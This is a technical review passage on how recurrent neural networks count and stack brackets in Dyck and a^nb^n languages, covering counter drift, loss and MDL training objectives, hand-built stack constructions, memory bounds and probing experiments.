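The LSTMs may have miscounted before their first failure at position 917, because this measure detects a wrong count only when the depth is close to zero. In the 2023 measurements, Dyck-1 strings of this length have an average depth of 27, and only about two of the 1,000 positions, including the last, have depth zero. At every other position, the correct prediction is that `)` is legal, and a unit that has lost several counts will still predict this until the depth falls close to zero, which in many strings happens near the end.

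El-Naggar and colleagues used zigzag strings to find out how each kind of network fails. These strings alternate runs of opening brackets with equally long runs of closing ones. With runs of 500, the number of open brackets first returns to zero at symbol 1,000. Most LSTMs failed shortly before that point, indicating that the string was complete while a few brackets were still open. ReLU networks failed mostly at symbol 1,000, because their count had not yet reached zero. The GRUs failed soon after the first closing brackets.

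The LSTMs also did better on zigzags with shorter runs. That fits a forget gate slightly below 1, which shrinks the count by more at each step when the count is higher. El-Naggar and colleagues briefly inspected the trained LSTMs and found saturated gates in only a few. The LSTM that Weiss and colleagues trained on $a^nb^n$ erred in the opposite direction, accepting strings with one extra $b$, so the two experiments probably involved different kinds of drift.

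A 2023 experiment on ReLU networks by El-Naggar and colleagues shows how much depth matters compared with length. They turned each opening bracket of their Dyck-1 strings into a closing one with probability one half. A ReLU unit cannot go below zero, so a closing bracket has no effect when nothing is open, and the researchers set the targets to match. In the altered 1,000-symbol strings, the count peaks at about 7 on average, compared with 56 in the originals. Five networks trained on short altered strings, starting from random weights and using squared error, learned the task. They got all the altered 1,000-symbol strings right but only 3.2% of the Dyck-1 strings of the same length.

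### Why training stops short of an exact count

The conditions for exact counting are easiest to see in a network with one linear unit:

$$h_t = U h_{t-1} + \begin{cases} a & \text{for an opening bracket} \\ b & \text{for a closing bracket} \end{cases}$$

*Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde, 2023) proves that $U = 1$ and $b = -a$ are together necessary and sufficient for this unit to be zero after exactly those strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, in any order.

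The "only if" part follows from a few short strings. The unit must return to zero after `()`, so $b = -Ua$. After `(())` it holds $aU(U^2 - 1)$, which must also be zero. $a$ can't be 0, because `(` would then look balanced, so $U$ must be 0, 1 or −1. If $U = 0$, then $b = 0$ and a lone `)` looks balanced. If $U = -1$, `((` looks balanced, so $U$ must be 1.

Training can satisfy these equations only approximately, which is good enough on short strings. El-Naggar and colleagues trained such units to tell whether a string had more opening than closing brackets. Networks without a bias term that trained on 4-symbol strings reached 100% accuracy at that length, but averaged 94.8% at 20 symbols and 89.3% at 50. Training on 8-symbol strings raised accuracy to 96.9% at 20 symbols and 92.7% at 50. The weights moved closer to the exact values as the training strings got longer, but did not reach them.

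Longer training does not close the gap in practice. In the 2022 experiments, El-Naggar and colleagues compared 60 LSTMs from different stages of training and found that those with lower validation loss tended to count correctly for longer. A linear fit on the logarithm of the loss explained about half the variation in the first point of failure ($R^2 = 0.51$). But the loss fell more slowly as training went on, and no LSTM got a 1,000-symbol string right. The sigmoid accounts for some of this slowness. Its slope shrinks as a gate approaches saturation, to about 0.00005 at an input of 10, so changes in the gate's weights affect the loss less.

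Another obstacle is that the exact counter may not have the lowest loss. El-Naggar and colleagues tested this on a single ReLU unit by varying its weights in small steps around the exact values, with $U$ between 0.9995 and 1.0005 and $a$ between 0.98 and 1.02. The exact weights stayed correct longest on strings of 1,000 symbols, but other weights had a lower loss on strings of the lengths used in training. This was true for both squared error and cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer).

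To see how this can happen, suppose a unit holds the exact depth $h$, and an output $\sigma(h - 0.5)$ predicts whether `)` is legal. The output is 0.38 at depth 0 and 0.62 at depth 1, which are on the correct sides of 0.5 but far from the targets of 0 and 1. If each `(` instead adds slightly more than 1, the unit's value becomes too high by an amount that grows with the number of brackets opened so far. This moves the output closer to its target of 1 when a bracket is open, but further from its target of 0 when none is.

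Every return to zero comes immediately after a position at depth 1 with the same excess. The outputs at these two positions are equally far from their targets, so a small excess lowers the loss at depth 1 by as much as it raises the loss at zero. All the remaining positions have at least one bracket open, so the excess only lowers the loss there. The inexact counter therefore has the lower loss on any string that goes deeper than 1. This calculation assumes a fixed output layer, but training also adjusts that layer, which changes the balance.

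El-Naggar and colleagues also started training from the exact weights. Before training, the network got every string right, including those of 1,000 symbols. After training with squared error, ten networks averaged 1.2% accuracy on the 1,000-symbol strings. With cross-entropy, the average was 2.9%. Training moved away from a perfect solution, so for this architecture at least, the failure is more than bad luck in the search for weights.

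### The LSTM's loss

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, asked the same question for $a^nb^n$ instead of brackets. They built a three-unit LSTM by hand, following the recipe of Weiss and colleagues, and used weights of 127 to saturate the gates. With weights that large, the sigmoid and tanh round to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the counter doesn't drift. The network was right on every string up to n = 1,500, the largest n they tested.

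Lan and colleagues then trained same-sized LSTMs as language models, in 3,360 configurations that varied the amount of data, the initial weights, the random seed and several standard methods for reducing overfitting. The network with the best validation loss had trained on strings up to n = 21. It was correct up to n = 72, and at n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few. The validation strings, which they used to decide when to stop training and which network to choose, ended at n = 71. The closeness of these two limits may be a coincidence, but the procedure did not test the count beyond n = 71.

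One unit of this network counts and ends slightly below zero, as a leaking counter would. If a leak were the only fault and the network's decision threshold were half a count, a forget gate of about 0.9999 would explain a failure at n = 73. With the same gate, the count would be off by only 0.04 at n = 21. Such a small error would barely show on the training strings, and a linear probe tested on strings of that length would recover the count almost perfectly.

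The trained network's cross-entropy on the training data was almost the same as the hand-built network's, 0.358. The best network trained without early stopping or weight penalties had a slightly lower cross-entropy, 0.357, but did worse on long strings. The training strings were a random sample, so a network that fits chance patterns in them can have a lower loss on them than a network with the true probabilities.

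Researchers often add a penalty on large weights to discourage this kind of overfitting. L1 penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, and L2 the sum of their squares. Both discourage saturated counters, because saturation requires large weights. With a standard L2 penalty at the lowest strength Lan and colleagues tried, the best loss they found was about 37,200 near the hand-built network and 42 near the trained one.

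### Minimum description length

Lan and colleagues propose to penalize the information in the weights instead of their size. The minimum description length (MDL) principle chooses the hypothesis with the smallest total

$$|H| + |D : H|$$

where $|H|$ is the number of bits needed to write down the network and $|D:H|$ the number needed to encode the data with its help. The second term corresponds to the usual cross-entropy. For the first, they write each weight as a fraction and encode its sign, numerator and denominator. A weight of 127 then costs about 19 bits and a weight of 0.573, which is 573/1000, costs 43. Under L2 the order is reversed, since 127 contributes 16,129 to the penalty and 0.573 only 0.33.

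The hand-built network scores about 3,920 under this measure and the best trained network about 5,880. Lan and colleagues also varied the hand-built network's weights along two random directions. With L1 or L2, the variant with the lowest loss was less accurate on the test strings than the hand-built network, whereas with MDL the hand-built network itself had the lowest loss.

This last result is weaker than it sounds. Lan and colleagues chose 127 over 128 because it saves bits, and almost any random change to a whole number produces a long fraction, so the description would have grown even if the original network had counted badly. They also warn that they explored only a small part of the weight space.

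An earlier experiment that used MDL to find networks gives better evidence. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, could not use gradients because the description length jumps as the weights change. Instead, they ran a genetic algorithm on 125,000 networks for 25,000 generations. At each step, the algorithm compared two networks and replaced the worse one with a randomly changed copy of the better one. The change could add or remove a unit or a connection, alter a weight, or replace an activation function.

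From 500 Dyck-1 strings, the search found a network whose memory is a single unit holding $1 - d$, where $d$ is the depth. The output unit for the end of the string takes the same value, which is 1 when no bracket is open and zero or negative otherwise. The network replaces negative outputs with zero before converting the outputs to probabilities. The output for the closing bracket is $(2 + d)/3$ rounded down, which is 0 at depth 0 and at least 1 at every greater depth. The network therefore gives zero probability to ending the string while a bracket is open, however deep the nesting, and to closing a bracket when none is open.

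Lan and colleagues could prove this because the network is so small. It still does not model its training data perfectly. In that data, the next symbol was an opening bracket with a constant probability of 0.3, but the network's probability falls as the depth rises, to 0.2 at depth 4 and 0.11 at depth 10. Strings seldom get that deep, so the error has little effect.

The same paper reports that the best standard network, an LSTM, was correct at only 10.8% of steps on Dyck-1. This is consistent with the 2019 results because the criterion was much stricter. A step counted as correct only if every illegal symbol had a probability below 0.005, and the standard networks computed their probabilities with a softmax, which never gives exactly zero.

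The scores on $a^nb^n$ also need careful interpretation. The best standard networks reached 99.8%, but the test strings averaged more than 500 b's, and the score mainly covered predictions of the b's after the first one and of the end of the string. A network that always predicted b, and so missed the end of every string, would also have scored about 99.8%.

The genetic search failed on Dyck-2. A hand-built network with a stack had a lower description length than the network the search found, so the objective favoured the right kind of solution but the search did not reach it. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) also attributes the failure to the limits of the search.

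### Recent tests

Lan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no network trained by gradient descent that performed well on $a^nb^n$ or Dyck-1 strings orders of magnitude longer than its training strings. The LSTM that Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and Schmidhuber trained in 2002 is nearly an exception, but they trained it on $a^nb^nc^n$ and used a Kalman filter instead of ordinary gradient descent. *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* (2023) compared LSTMs, networks with external memory, and MDL networks. According to Lan and colleagues' summary of its results, recurrent networks trained with standard losses generalized poorly from small amounts of data, and the MDL networks did significantly better.

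Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, trained networks to accept or reject whole strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. Accuracy fell significantly as the illegal strings were made more similar to the legal ones. They conclude that the counters in LSTM cell states tend to collapse, and that easy negative examples can hide the collapse. Even a classifier on top of a random, untrained recurrent network did better than chance. This problem affects next-character prediction less, because every string contains positions at depth 0 right beside positions at depth 1. However, next-character prediction has a different limitation, which is that the networks never see a string in which a bracket closes before it opens.

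Dave and colleagues add that the classifier can fail even when the cell state does count, because it takes the hidden state as input, where tanh maps large counts to nearly the same value.

In *On Subquadratic Architectures*, Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026) compared xLSTM, a descendant of the LSTM, with Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, two other designs that can replace most of the attention layers in a language model. They report that, on inputs well beyond its training length, xLSTM solves both counting tasks and tasks that require tracking a finite state. They credit its gates, which they say allow more flexible and stable corrections to memory. The comparison comes from xLSTM's own developers, including Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM. Suzgun and colleagues also found high accuracy beyond the training length in 2019, before tests on longer strings exposed the drift. To establish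 that a trained counter is exact, researchers would have to examine its weights, as El-Naggar and colleagues did for the ReLU unit, or prove its behaviour at every depth, as Lan and colleagues did for the network they evolved.

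## How can a fixed-size state hold a stack?

Counts cannot distinguish `([` from `[(`, so a network that reads two types of bracket has to store their order. A fixed-size vector can do this by packing the whole stack into the digits of one number or by giving each nesting level its own group of units. Both methods have a maximum depth because the number of digits or units is limited.

### A stack in one number

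Let 0 stand for a round bracket and 1 for a square one. Bhattamishra and colleagues use an encoding that Siegelmann and Sontag introduced in 1992, in which a single number $v$ holds the whole stack. It starts at 0, and the operations on an item $I$ are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{push:}\quad v &\to \tfrac{1}{4}v + \tfrac{1}{2}I + \tfrac{1}{4} \\
\text{pop:}\quad v &\to 4v - 2I - 1
\end{aligned}
$$

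| Operation | $v$ | $v$ in base 4 | Stack contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | empty |
| push 1 | 0.75 | 0.3 | `[` |
| push 0 | 0.4375 | 0.13 | `[(` |
| pop 0 | 0.75 | 0.3 | `[` |
| pop 1 | 0 | 0 | empty |

Each open bracket is one digit in base 4, 1 for round and 3 for square, with the latest bracket just after the point. A push moves every digit one place to the right and writes the new digit in the gap. A pop removes the leading digit and moves the others one place to the left. The prefix `([` gives 0.31 in base 4, or 0.8125, which is different from the value for `[(`.

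Before a pop, the network has to read the top item. If the item is a round bracket, $v$ lies between 0.25 and 0.5, and if it is a square one, between 0.75 and 1. So $4v - 2$, cut off below 0 and above 1, is exactly 0 in the first range and exactly 1 in the second. This works because the encoding never uses the digits 0 and 2, which leaves a gap between the ranges. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), which uses the same digits to store a Turing machine's tape, gives this gap as the reason that continuous functions can tell the leading digits apart. Ordinary binary has no such gap, since 0.0111 and 0.1000 differ by only one unit in the last place.

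Bhattamishra and colleagues use this encoding to build a recurrent network that can simulate any deterministic pushdown automaton. The network processes each symbol with five layers of units. The first two layers identify the combination of automaton state, input symbol and top item. The next two compute what the stack would be after a push, after a pop and with no change, and set two of these three candidates to zero. The last layer adds the three together. To keep or erase a candidate $x$ without multiplying, the network adds a control signal $s$, subtracts 1, and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. Since $x$ is between 0 and 1, this leaves it unchanged when $s = 1$ and gives 0 when $s = 0$.

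Two such stacks can act as the tape of a Turing machine, one holding the symbols to the left of the machine's position and the other those to the right. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) uses this construction to prove that simple recurrent networks are Turing-complete if their numbers have unlimited precision. Bates (2026), in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, implements the construction in code that sets all the weights without training. For balanced brackets, one of his stacks holds the unread input and the other holds the unmatched opening brackets.

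### What each level costs

A stack of $n$ items is encoded as an odd number divided by $4^n$, so storing it exactly takes $2n$ binary places. A 32-bit fixed-point number with one bit for the sign has 31 places, enough for 15 items. The usual 32-bit floating-point format has 24 binary digits and holds 12 items, and the 16-bit format holds 5. When a stack is too deep for the format, rounding first corrupts the oldest bracket, which is the last one the network will use.

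Errors also cause problems well before that point, as they did in the networks that counted by halving and doubling, but here each pop multiplies them by 4. With ten brackets open, an error of one millionth grows to 0.26 after nine pops, when the network has to read the type of the outermost bracket. The error is then larger than the gap between the two ranges, so the network can read a square bracket as a round one.

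Merrill thinks gradient descent is unlikely to find such encodings, because slight changes in the weights ruin them. Dave and colleagues add that a network may have less usable precision than its number format provides. If its dynamics pull nearby states towards the same stable point, the small differences between those states disappear, and the one-number stack stores its older items in those differences.

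In an LSTM, the forget gate can divide an entry of the cell state by 4, but only by holding steady at 1/4, an unsaturated value. It cannot multiply the entry by 4, as a pop requires, because a gate never exceeds 1. The stored number would instead have to pass through the hidden state and the candidate, and tanh would distort it on the way.

The possible values of $v$ form a fractal. Each push maps the whole set onto a quarter-size copy of itself, on the left for a round bracket and on the right for a square one. In 2000, Tabor described fractal encodings of context-free grammars for simple networks, in a theoretical analysis that did not cover learning.

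### A slot for each level

Hewitt and colleagues rule out the one-number stack by assuming that each unit has a fixed number of bits, however deep the nesting. Their networks cannot generate Dyck-k, so the researchers study Dyck-(k,m), which limits nesting depth to m. They consider this limit realistic because clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses, as in "Laws the lawmaker the reporter questions writes are", rarely go more than three deep.

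The state can be divided into $m$ slots of $k$ units each. An empty slot contains only zeros. An occupied slot has a single 1, whose position gives the bracket's type. With two types, for example, `(` is 10 and `[` is 01.

In their simple recurrent network, slot 1 always holds the top of the stack. A push moves the contents of every slot down one place and writes the new bracket in slot 1. A pop moves everything up one place, which overwrites the top item. A matrix can perform either shift, but a simple recurrent network multiplies its state by the same matrix $W$ at every symbol, so it cannot use one matrix for pushes and another for pops.

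Hewitt and colleagues solve this by doubling the memory. One half of the state holds the stack if the last symbol was an opening bracket, the other half holds it if the last symbol was a closing bracket, and the unused half is all zeros. At each step, $W$ adds the halves to recover the stack, then writes a pushed version to one half and a popped version to the other. The input symbol determines which half is kept and which is set to zero.

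To see how, let $u$ be the bit that $W$ moves into a given unit, and let $\beta$ be a number large enough for the sigmoid to round to exactly 1 at $\beta$ and exactly 0 at $-\beta$. In the half that matches the input symbol, the unit receives

$$2\beta u - \beta,$$

which is $\beta$ if $u = 1$ and $-\beta$ if $u = 0$, so the sigmoid returns $u$ unchanged. In the other half, the input symbol subtracts a further $2\beta$. The unit then receives $-\beta$ or $-3\beta$, and the sigmoid returns 0 in both cases.

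With two types and three slots, the string `([])` gives:

| Symbol read | Push half | Pop half |
|---|---|---|
| `(` | 10 00 00 | 00 00 00 |
| `[` | 01 10 00 | 00 00 00 |
| `]` | 00 00 00 | 10 00 00 |
| `)` | 00 00 00 | 00 00 00 |

The sigmoid rounds every unit back to 0 or 1 at each symbol, so small errors disappear instead of accumulating. This network therefore handles long strings as reliably as short ones, unlike the trained counters in the previous section, which drifted as strings got longer.

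The output layer computes a weighted sum for each possible next symbol. A closing bracket is legal if slot 1 contains its partner, an opening bracket is legal if slot $m$ is empty, and the string may end if all slots are empty. In the proof for two bracket types, the network permits a symbol if it assigns that symbol a probability of at least 1/6. At most three symbols are legal at any point, and the network divides nearly all the probability about equally among them, so each gets at least about 1/3.

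### A stack made of gates

The LSTM needs only one copy of the stack, because its gates can treat each slot differently. Here slot 1 holds the bottom of the stack, and a bracket stays in the same slot until it closes. The cell state contains the whole stack, but the output gate lets only the top item through to the hidden state. The string `([()])` with three slots gives:

| Symbol read | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Visible in the hidden state |
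|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | `(` | empty | empty | slot 1 |
| `[` | `(` | `[` | empty | slot 2 |
| `(` | `(` | `[` | `(` | slot 3 |
| `)` | `(` | `[` | empty | slot 2 |
| `]` | `(` | empty | empty | slot 1 |
| `)` | empty | empty | empty | none |

When the network reads an opening bracket, the candidate contains a copy of the new bracket for every slot. The input gate is 1 only for the first free slot, so the bracket is stored there. The forget gate is 1 for every slot, so the older brackets stay. When the network reads a closing bracket, it stores nothing new. The forget gate is 0 for the top slot, which erases its bracket, and 1 for the slots below, which keep theirs.

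The gates select the right slot using the previous hidden state, in which only the old top slot is nonzero. *The Unreasonable Syntactic Expressivity of RNNs*, Hewitt's blog post about the paper, works through an example. Suppose the top is in slot 3 and an opening bracket arrives. The input gate of slot 4 receives 1 because slot 3 was the top, another 1 because the symbol is an opening bracket, and a bias of −1.5, for a total of 0.5. The gate of slot 5 receives only the second 1 and the bias, for a total of −0.5. Multiplying all the weights by a large constant turns these totals into gate values of 1 and 0. Slot 1 has no slot before it, so its gate opens only if the whole hidden state is zero.

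The output gate is harder to set, because it must expose the new top of the stack without access to the new cell state. It computes the new top's position from the old position and the current bracket, since an opening bracket moves the top up one slot and a closing bracket moves it down one. After a pop, the `[` in slot 2 reappears in the hidden state, which contained no trace of it one step earlier.

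The LSTM's candidate depends only on the current symbol, so the matrix connecting it to the previous hidden state can be zero. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this matrix corresponds to $W$ in the simple network, so their LSTM manages its memory using only its gates.

A linear probe would recover depth perfectly from either the cell state or the hidden state, although no unit acts as a counter. Each occupied slot in the cell state contains a single 1, so the entries sum to the depth. In the hidden state, the position of the one visible slot gives the depth. The cell state also contains the bracket beneath the top, but a probe for that bracket on the hidden state could do no better than chance. In the one-number stack, a linear probe for depth would do badly, because $v$ depends mainly on the type of the latest bracket.

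### How many units?

With $k$ units per slot, the LSTM needs $mk$ units and the simple network needs $2mk$. Hewitt and colleagues reduce these counts when there are many bracket types by giving each type a binary code of $\lceil \log_2 k \rceil$ bits.

Such codes can be hard to tell apart with a weighted sum. An output layer that detects 0001 by checking for a 1 in the last place also responds to 1111. Hewitt and colleagues therefore store each code together with its complement, so that 0001 becomes 0001 1110. To test for a type, the output layer multiplies the stored pattern by that type's pattern, entry by entry, and adds the products. The result is the number of bits on which the two codes agree, which is $\lceil \log_2 k \rceil$ for the right type and at least one less for every other type.

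They add $\lceil \log_2 k \rceil - 1$ units with a constant value to each occupied slot, which lets the output layer subtract that amount from every score. Only the right type then has a positive score. Each slot takes $3\lceil \log_2 k \rceil - 1$ units, and the totals are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{simple network:}\quad & 6m\lceil \log_2 k \rceil - 2m \\
\text{LSTM:}\quad & 3m\lceil \log_2 k \rceil - m
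\end{aligned}
$$

For two types and a maximum depth of 10, this is 40 units for the simple network and 20 for the LSTM. The number of possible stack contents is

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{10} = 2{,}047.$$

Hewitt and colleagues also prove that no network can do much better, whatever its update rule. Consider the strings that begin with $m$ opening brackets. There are $k^m$ such beginnings, and each requires a different sequence of closing brackets. If two of them led to the same state, the network would have to permit the same closing sequences after both, and would be wrong for one. A state of $d$ units with $p$ bits each has $2^{dp}$ possible values, so

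$$2^{dp} \geq k^m, \quad\text{and therefore}\quad d \geq \frac{m \log_2 k}{p}.$$

With $p$ fixed, the minimum grows in proportion to $m \log k$, as the constructions do. For two types and depth 10, any network needs at least 10 bits. The LSTM construction uses 20 units that each only need to be 0 or 1, and the one-number stack uses 20 binary places. Both therefore use two bits per level, twice the minimum.

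The trained networks also had enough memory in principle. An LSTM with 8 hidden units in 32-bit arithmetic carries 16 numbers, or 512 bits, so the bound alone would allow it to distinguish Dyck-2 stacks down to depth 512, though training may not make use of those bits.

### A stack or a lookup table

Because Dyck-(k,m) has finitely many possible stack contents, a finite automaton can recognise it with one state for each. A network could therefore solve the language without anything like a stack, by assigning an unrelated pattern of activity to each of the 2,047 contents and storing, for each pattern and symbol, which pattern comes next. This lookup table would give the same answers as a stack on strings that never go deeper than 10.

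In the slot construction, reading `(` has the same effect whatever brackets are already open, so one rule for each of the four symbols covers every case. The table needs a separate entry for each case, with 2,046 for pushes and another 2,046 for pops, and the entry for `(` after `[[` doesn't help determine the entry for `(` after `[(`.

A table also needs far more units. The standard method of building an automaton into a recurrent network uses one unit for every combination of state and symbol, which comes to 8,188 for this language. For a vocabulary of 100,000 bracket types and a depth of 3, Hewitt and colleagues estimate that the table would need $10^{20}$ units and their LSTM would need 150.

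Probing for depth would not distinguish a stack from a table with one unit per state. A linear probe could read depth from the table by giving each unit a weight equal to the depth of its state, and a probe for the type of the top bracket could succeed in the same way. But the table has no entries for stack contents that never occurred in training, so it cannot handle them, whereas a stack can if each bracket and level occurred in training.

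Hewitt and colleagues tested this in a small experiment. They trained LSTM language models on Dyck-(k,m) with 2, 8, 32 or 128 bracket types and a maximum depth of 3 or 5, using their formula to set the number of hidden units. At each step, the program that generated the strings opened or closed a bracket with equal probability. If no bracket was open, it either opened one or ended the string, again with equal probability, and at maximum depth it always closed one. For depth 5, training strings had up to 180 symbols and test strings had 181 to 360. The longest training strings typically went from empty to full depth and back at least three times, so the network could not rely on shortcuts such as matching the first bracket with the last.

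The score measured only memory for bracket types. A closing bracket counted as correct if the network gave its type more than 80% of the probability it assigned to all closing brackets. Hewitt and colleagues computed the score separately for each distance between an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket, then averaged over distances so that the many adjacent pairs would not dominate the result. They left out whether the string could end and whether the stack was full, because a counter can determine both.

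After training on 20 million symbols, the networks had an error below 0.0001 in every configuration. With 128 types and depth 5, there are over 34 billion possible stack contents. The training data included about 0.03% of these, and only 31% of those that appeared in the test data. With 32 types, it included 15% of the possible stack contents and 58% of those in the test data.

A table with a separate entry for each stack would have failed on most of the stack contents in the 128-type test, so the result is good evidence that the network does not use such a table. The evidence is weaker with 2 or 8 types, because the training data covered every possible stack. The test strings were longer than the training strings but no deeper, so the experiment did not test what happens beyond the trained depth. Even the hand-built stack fails beyond that depth. In the simple network, pushing onto a full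 stack shifts the oldest bracket out of the last slot, so the network treats the string as complete one bracket too early.

### Which other memories compress?

Recurrent networks can store nested brackets compactly, but Svete, Chan and Cotterell (2024) show in *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs* that this does not imply they are especially suited to hierarchy. They consider automata whose memory is a list of at most $m$ symbols and that can change the whole list at each step, instead of only the top.

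Such an automaton fits into a small simple network if it meets three conditions. Its input symbols must fall into a small number $K$ of groups, each of which rearranges the list by one fixed linear operation. After that, each symbol may keep, erase or overwrite particular slots, but which slots these are must depend only on the symbol, not on the contents of the list. Finally, a single output layer must be able to compute the probabilities of the next symbol from the list. If $\Gamma$ is the set of symbols the list can hold, the network then needs at most

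$$K\,m\,\lceil \log_2(|\Gamma| + 1) \rceil$$

units. Dyck-(k,m) has two groups, because opening brackets shift the list one way and closing brackets the other. This gives $2m\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil$ units, which is again 40 for two types and depth 10. For 128 types and depth 5, it is 80, compared with 200 in the earlier simple network and 100 in the LSTM. The saving comes from leaving out the complements, which Svete and colleagues found unnecessary. An output unit looking for 0001 can give negative weights to the first three places, so that 1111 scores lower.

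An n-gram model, which predicts the next symbol from only the previous $n - 1$ symbols, meets the conditions even more easily. Each new symbol enters at the front of the list of recent symbols and shifts the others by one place, so there is only one group. A network needs 30 units to store the last ten symbols of a Dyck-2 string, although there are $4^{10}$ = 1,048,576 possible lists. This is fewer than the 40 units for the stack of depth 10, but the list records no hierarchy. The model can match a bracket with its partner only when both are within the last few symbols.

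The condition on the output layer excludes many automata. If every possible list has its own unrelated probabilities for the next symbol, the number of units the network needs grows with the size of the alphabet rather than its logarithm. Without conditions, lists of bounded length can represent every probabilistic finite automaton, and no method compresses all of them.

Svete and colleagues conclude that nothing inherent in recurrent language models favours hierarchical languages over others. They limit this claim to what the networks can represent compactly, so training could still find one kind of memory more easily than another. They also stress that their results do not suggest that recurrent networks are worse at hierarchical languages.

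Hewitt makes the same distinction in his blog post: "We prove that RNNs can do this, not that they learn to do this." He and his colleagues chose the weights in the constructions by hand. They speculate that the LSTMs they trained perform stack-like operations, but they did not examine the networks' states to find out.

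## What have probes read from networks trained on several bracket types?

A network that gets every Dyck-2 string right must hold the stack contents somewhere in its state, but we cannot tell from its answers what form the contents take or whether a simple probe could find them. Sennhauser and Berwick (2018) looked for them in LSTMs trained on bracket completion, and Bhattamishra and colleagues (2020) looked in LSTMs trained on next-character prediction. Both groups also decoded the depth. Sennhauser and Berwick could recover it only roughly, while Bhattamishra and colleagues recovered it with 100% accuracy.

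### Probes after bracket completion

Sennhauser and Berwick generated one million Dyck-2 strings of exactly 100 symbols, using square and curly brackets, and set half of them aside for testing. The shape of a string depended on the probability that a pair contained further brackets and the probability that another pair followed it. They drew new values between 0.4 and 0.8 for every string, so some strings were deeply nested and others nearly flat. Over the last third of a string, they lowered both probabilities steadily to zero.

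Each network turned every symbol into five numbers and passed them to an LSTM layer of 2 to 50 units. A single output unit then predicted either `]` or `}`. Success depended heavily on the initial weights, so Sennhauser and Berwick trained each network on 50-symbol strings before training it on full-length ones. The trained networks predicted the wrong bracket about 1% of the time with 20 units and 0.38% with 50.

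Sennhauser and Berwick's single-layer depth probe was off by an average of 7.04 levels on the frozen network with 2 units, and could only distinguish depths near zero from depths near the mean. With 50 units, the average error fell to 1.34 levels. They concluded that the state preserves depth "only marginally".

That may understate the accuracy of the 50-unit network, since a string of 100 symbols can reach a depth of 50. Even so, an average error of 1.34 rules out an exact count over the whole range, though readings may be better at shallow depths. Depth has the same parity as the number of symbols read, so the possible depths at any position are two apart, and a probe has to be off by less than 1 to choose between them. If one entry of the cell state had held an exact count, a single layer could have read it with almost no error.

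Sennhauser and Berwick's other probe, a second LSTM, recovered the types of the preceding brackets from the frozen network's state, starting with the latest. They scored only the type, square or curly, so guessing would give an error of 50%. They divided the symbols into relevant ones, which are brackets still open, and irrelevant ones, which belong to pairs that have already closed. After `{[{}][`, for example, only the first and last symbols are relevant, because no later answer depends on the four between them.

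In a network with 20 units, the decoder's error on the fourth-to-last symbol was 33% when that symbol was irrelevant and under 1.8% when it was relevant. By about the tenth-to-last symbol, the decoder could no longer recover irrelevant brackets.

The low error for open brackets cannot come from the top of the stack alone. If the fourth-to-last symbol is still open, the three symbols after it must follow one of three patterns:

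| Next three symbols | Position of the fourth-to-last bracket, counting from the top |
|---|---|
| open, open, open | fourth |
| open, open, close | second |
| open, close, open | second |

The bracket is therefore always beneath at least one other open bracket. The network did not need the bracket's type for the next answer, but had stored it for later use.

A plain record of recent symbols, like the n-gram memory that Svete and colleagues describe, would not explain the result either, because it would hold the fourth-to-last symbol equally well whether or not its pair had closed. The difference between 1.8% and 33% means that the network had mostly discarded closed brackets and kept open ones. To do that, it must have matched closing brackets to their opening brackets at least most of the time.

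The network erased closed brackets less completely than the LSTM that Hewitt and colleagues built by hand, whose cell state keeps no trace of them. An error of 33% is better than guessing, so some information remains, but part of it may come from more recent symbols. After `[{}]`, for instance, the fourth-to-last symbol has the same type as the last one, so a decoder can infer it from the last symbol.

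The hand-built stack needs two more units for each extra level of nesting, but in the trained networks, the number of units needed to keep the error under 5% grew exponentially with depth, and also with the distance between a bracket and its partner. Storing irrelevant symbols cannot account for this growth, since the networks discarded them quickly. Sennhauser and Berwick suggest that the additional units help training avoid poor solutions rather than add storage.

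They conclude that the LSTM learned which symbols matter without learning hierarchical rules, and that it relies on a statistical approximation. They base this on tests separate from the probes, in which the networks did badly on distances and depths missing from their training strings. The probes alone would not support the conclusion, because a stack also keeps open brackets and discards closed ones.

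### Probes after next-character prediction

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained LSTMs on sets of 10,000 strings, using strings of 2 to 50 symbols for most of the LSTMs. For each set, they tried about 56 combinations of settings, with 4 to 256 hidden units and one or two layers. To decode the depth, they gave the cell state of an LSTM already trained on Dyck-2 to a probe, a small network with one hidden layer of 32 units. The probe gave the right depth at every step for 100% of the strings it had not seen.

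They also projected the hidden states onto a plane with t-SNE, a method designed to keep nearby vectors close together, and coloured each point by its depth. The plot gives only an impression of the hidden state, and the probe's score applies to the cell state instead.

The table compares the two depth experiments. Its entries for the greatest possible depth follow from the lengths and depth limits of the training strings.

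| | Sennhauser and Berwick | Bhattamishra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training task | bracket completion | next-character prediction |
| Greatest possible depth | 50 | 25 or less |
| State given to the probe | hidden and cell state | cell state |
| Probe | one layer | one hidden layer of 32 units |
| Measure | average distance from the true depth | share of strings with every depth right |
| Result | 1.34 with 50 units | 100% |

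The error measures do not explain the gap. Bhattamishra and colleagues used the stricter measure, on which a probe that was off by more than one level on average would have scored close to zero. The choice of state does not explain it either, since Sennhauser and Berwick gave their probe both the cell state and the hidden state.

The depth range and the form of the probe may both have contributed. A count that is accurate to depth 10 can drift or flatten out well before depth 50. A probe with a hidden layer can also read depth that the state represents along a curve, for example if the steps between levels shrink as nesting deepens. A single-layer probe would make errors on such a state even if every depth had a distinct value.

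### A stack that does not record its depth

The training tasks probably matter too, because bracket completion, unlike next-character prediction, never requires the network to detect an empty stack. A network could therefore complete brackets perfectly even if no probe could recover the depth from its state.

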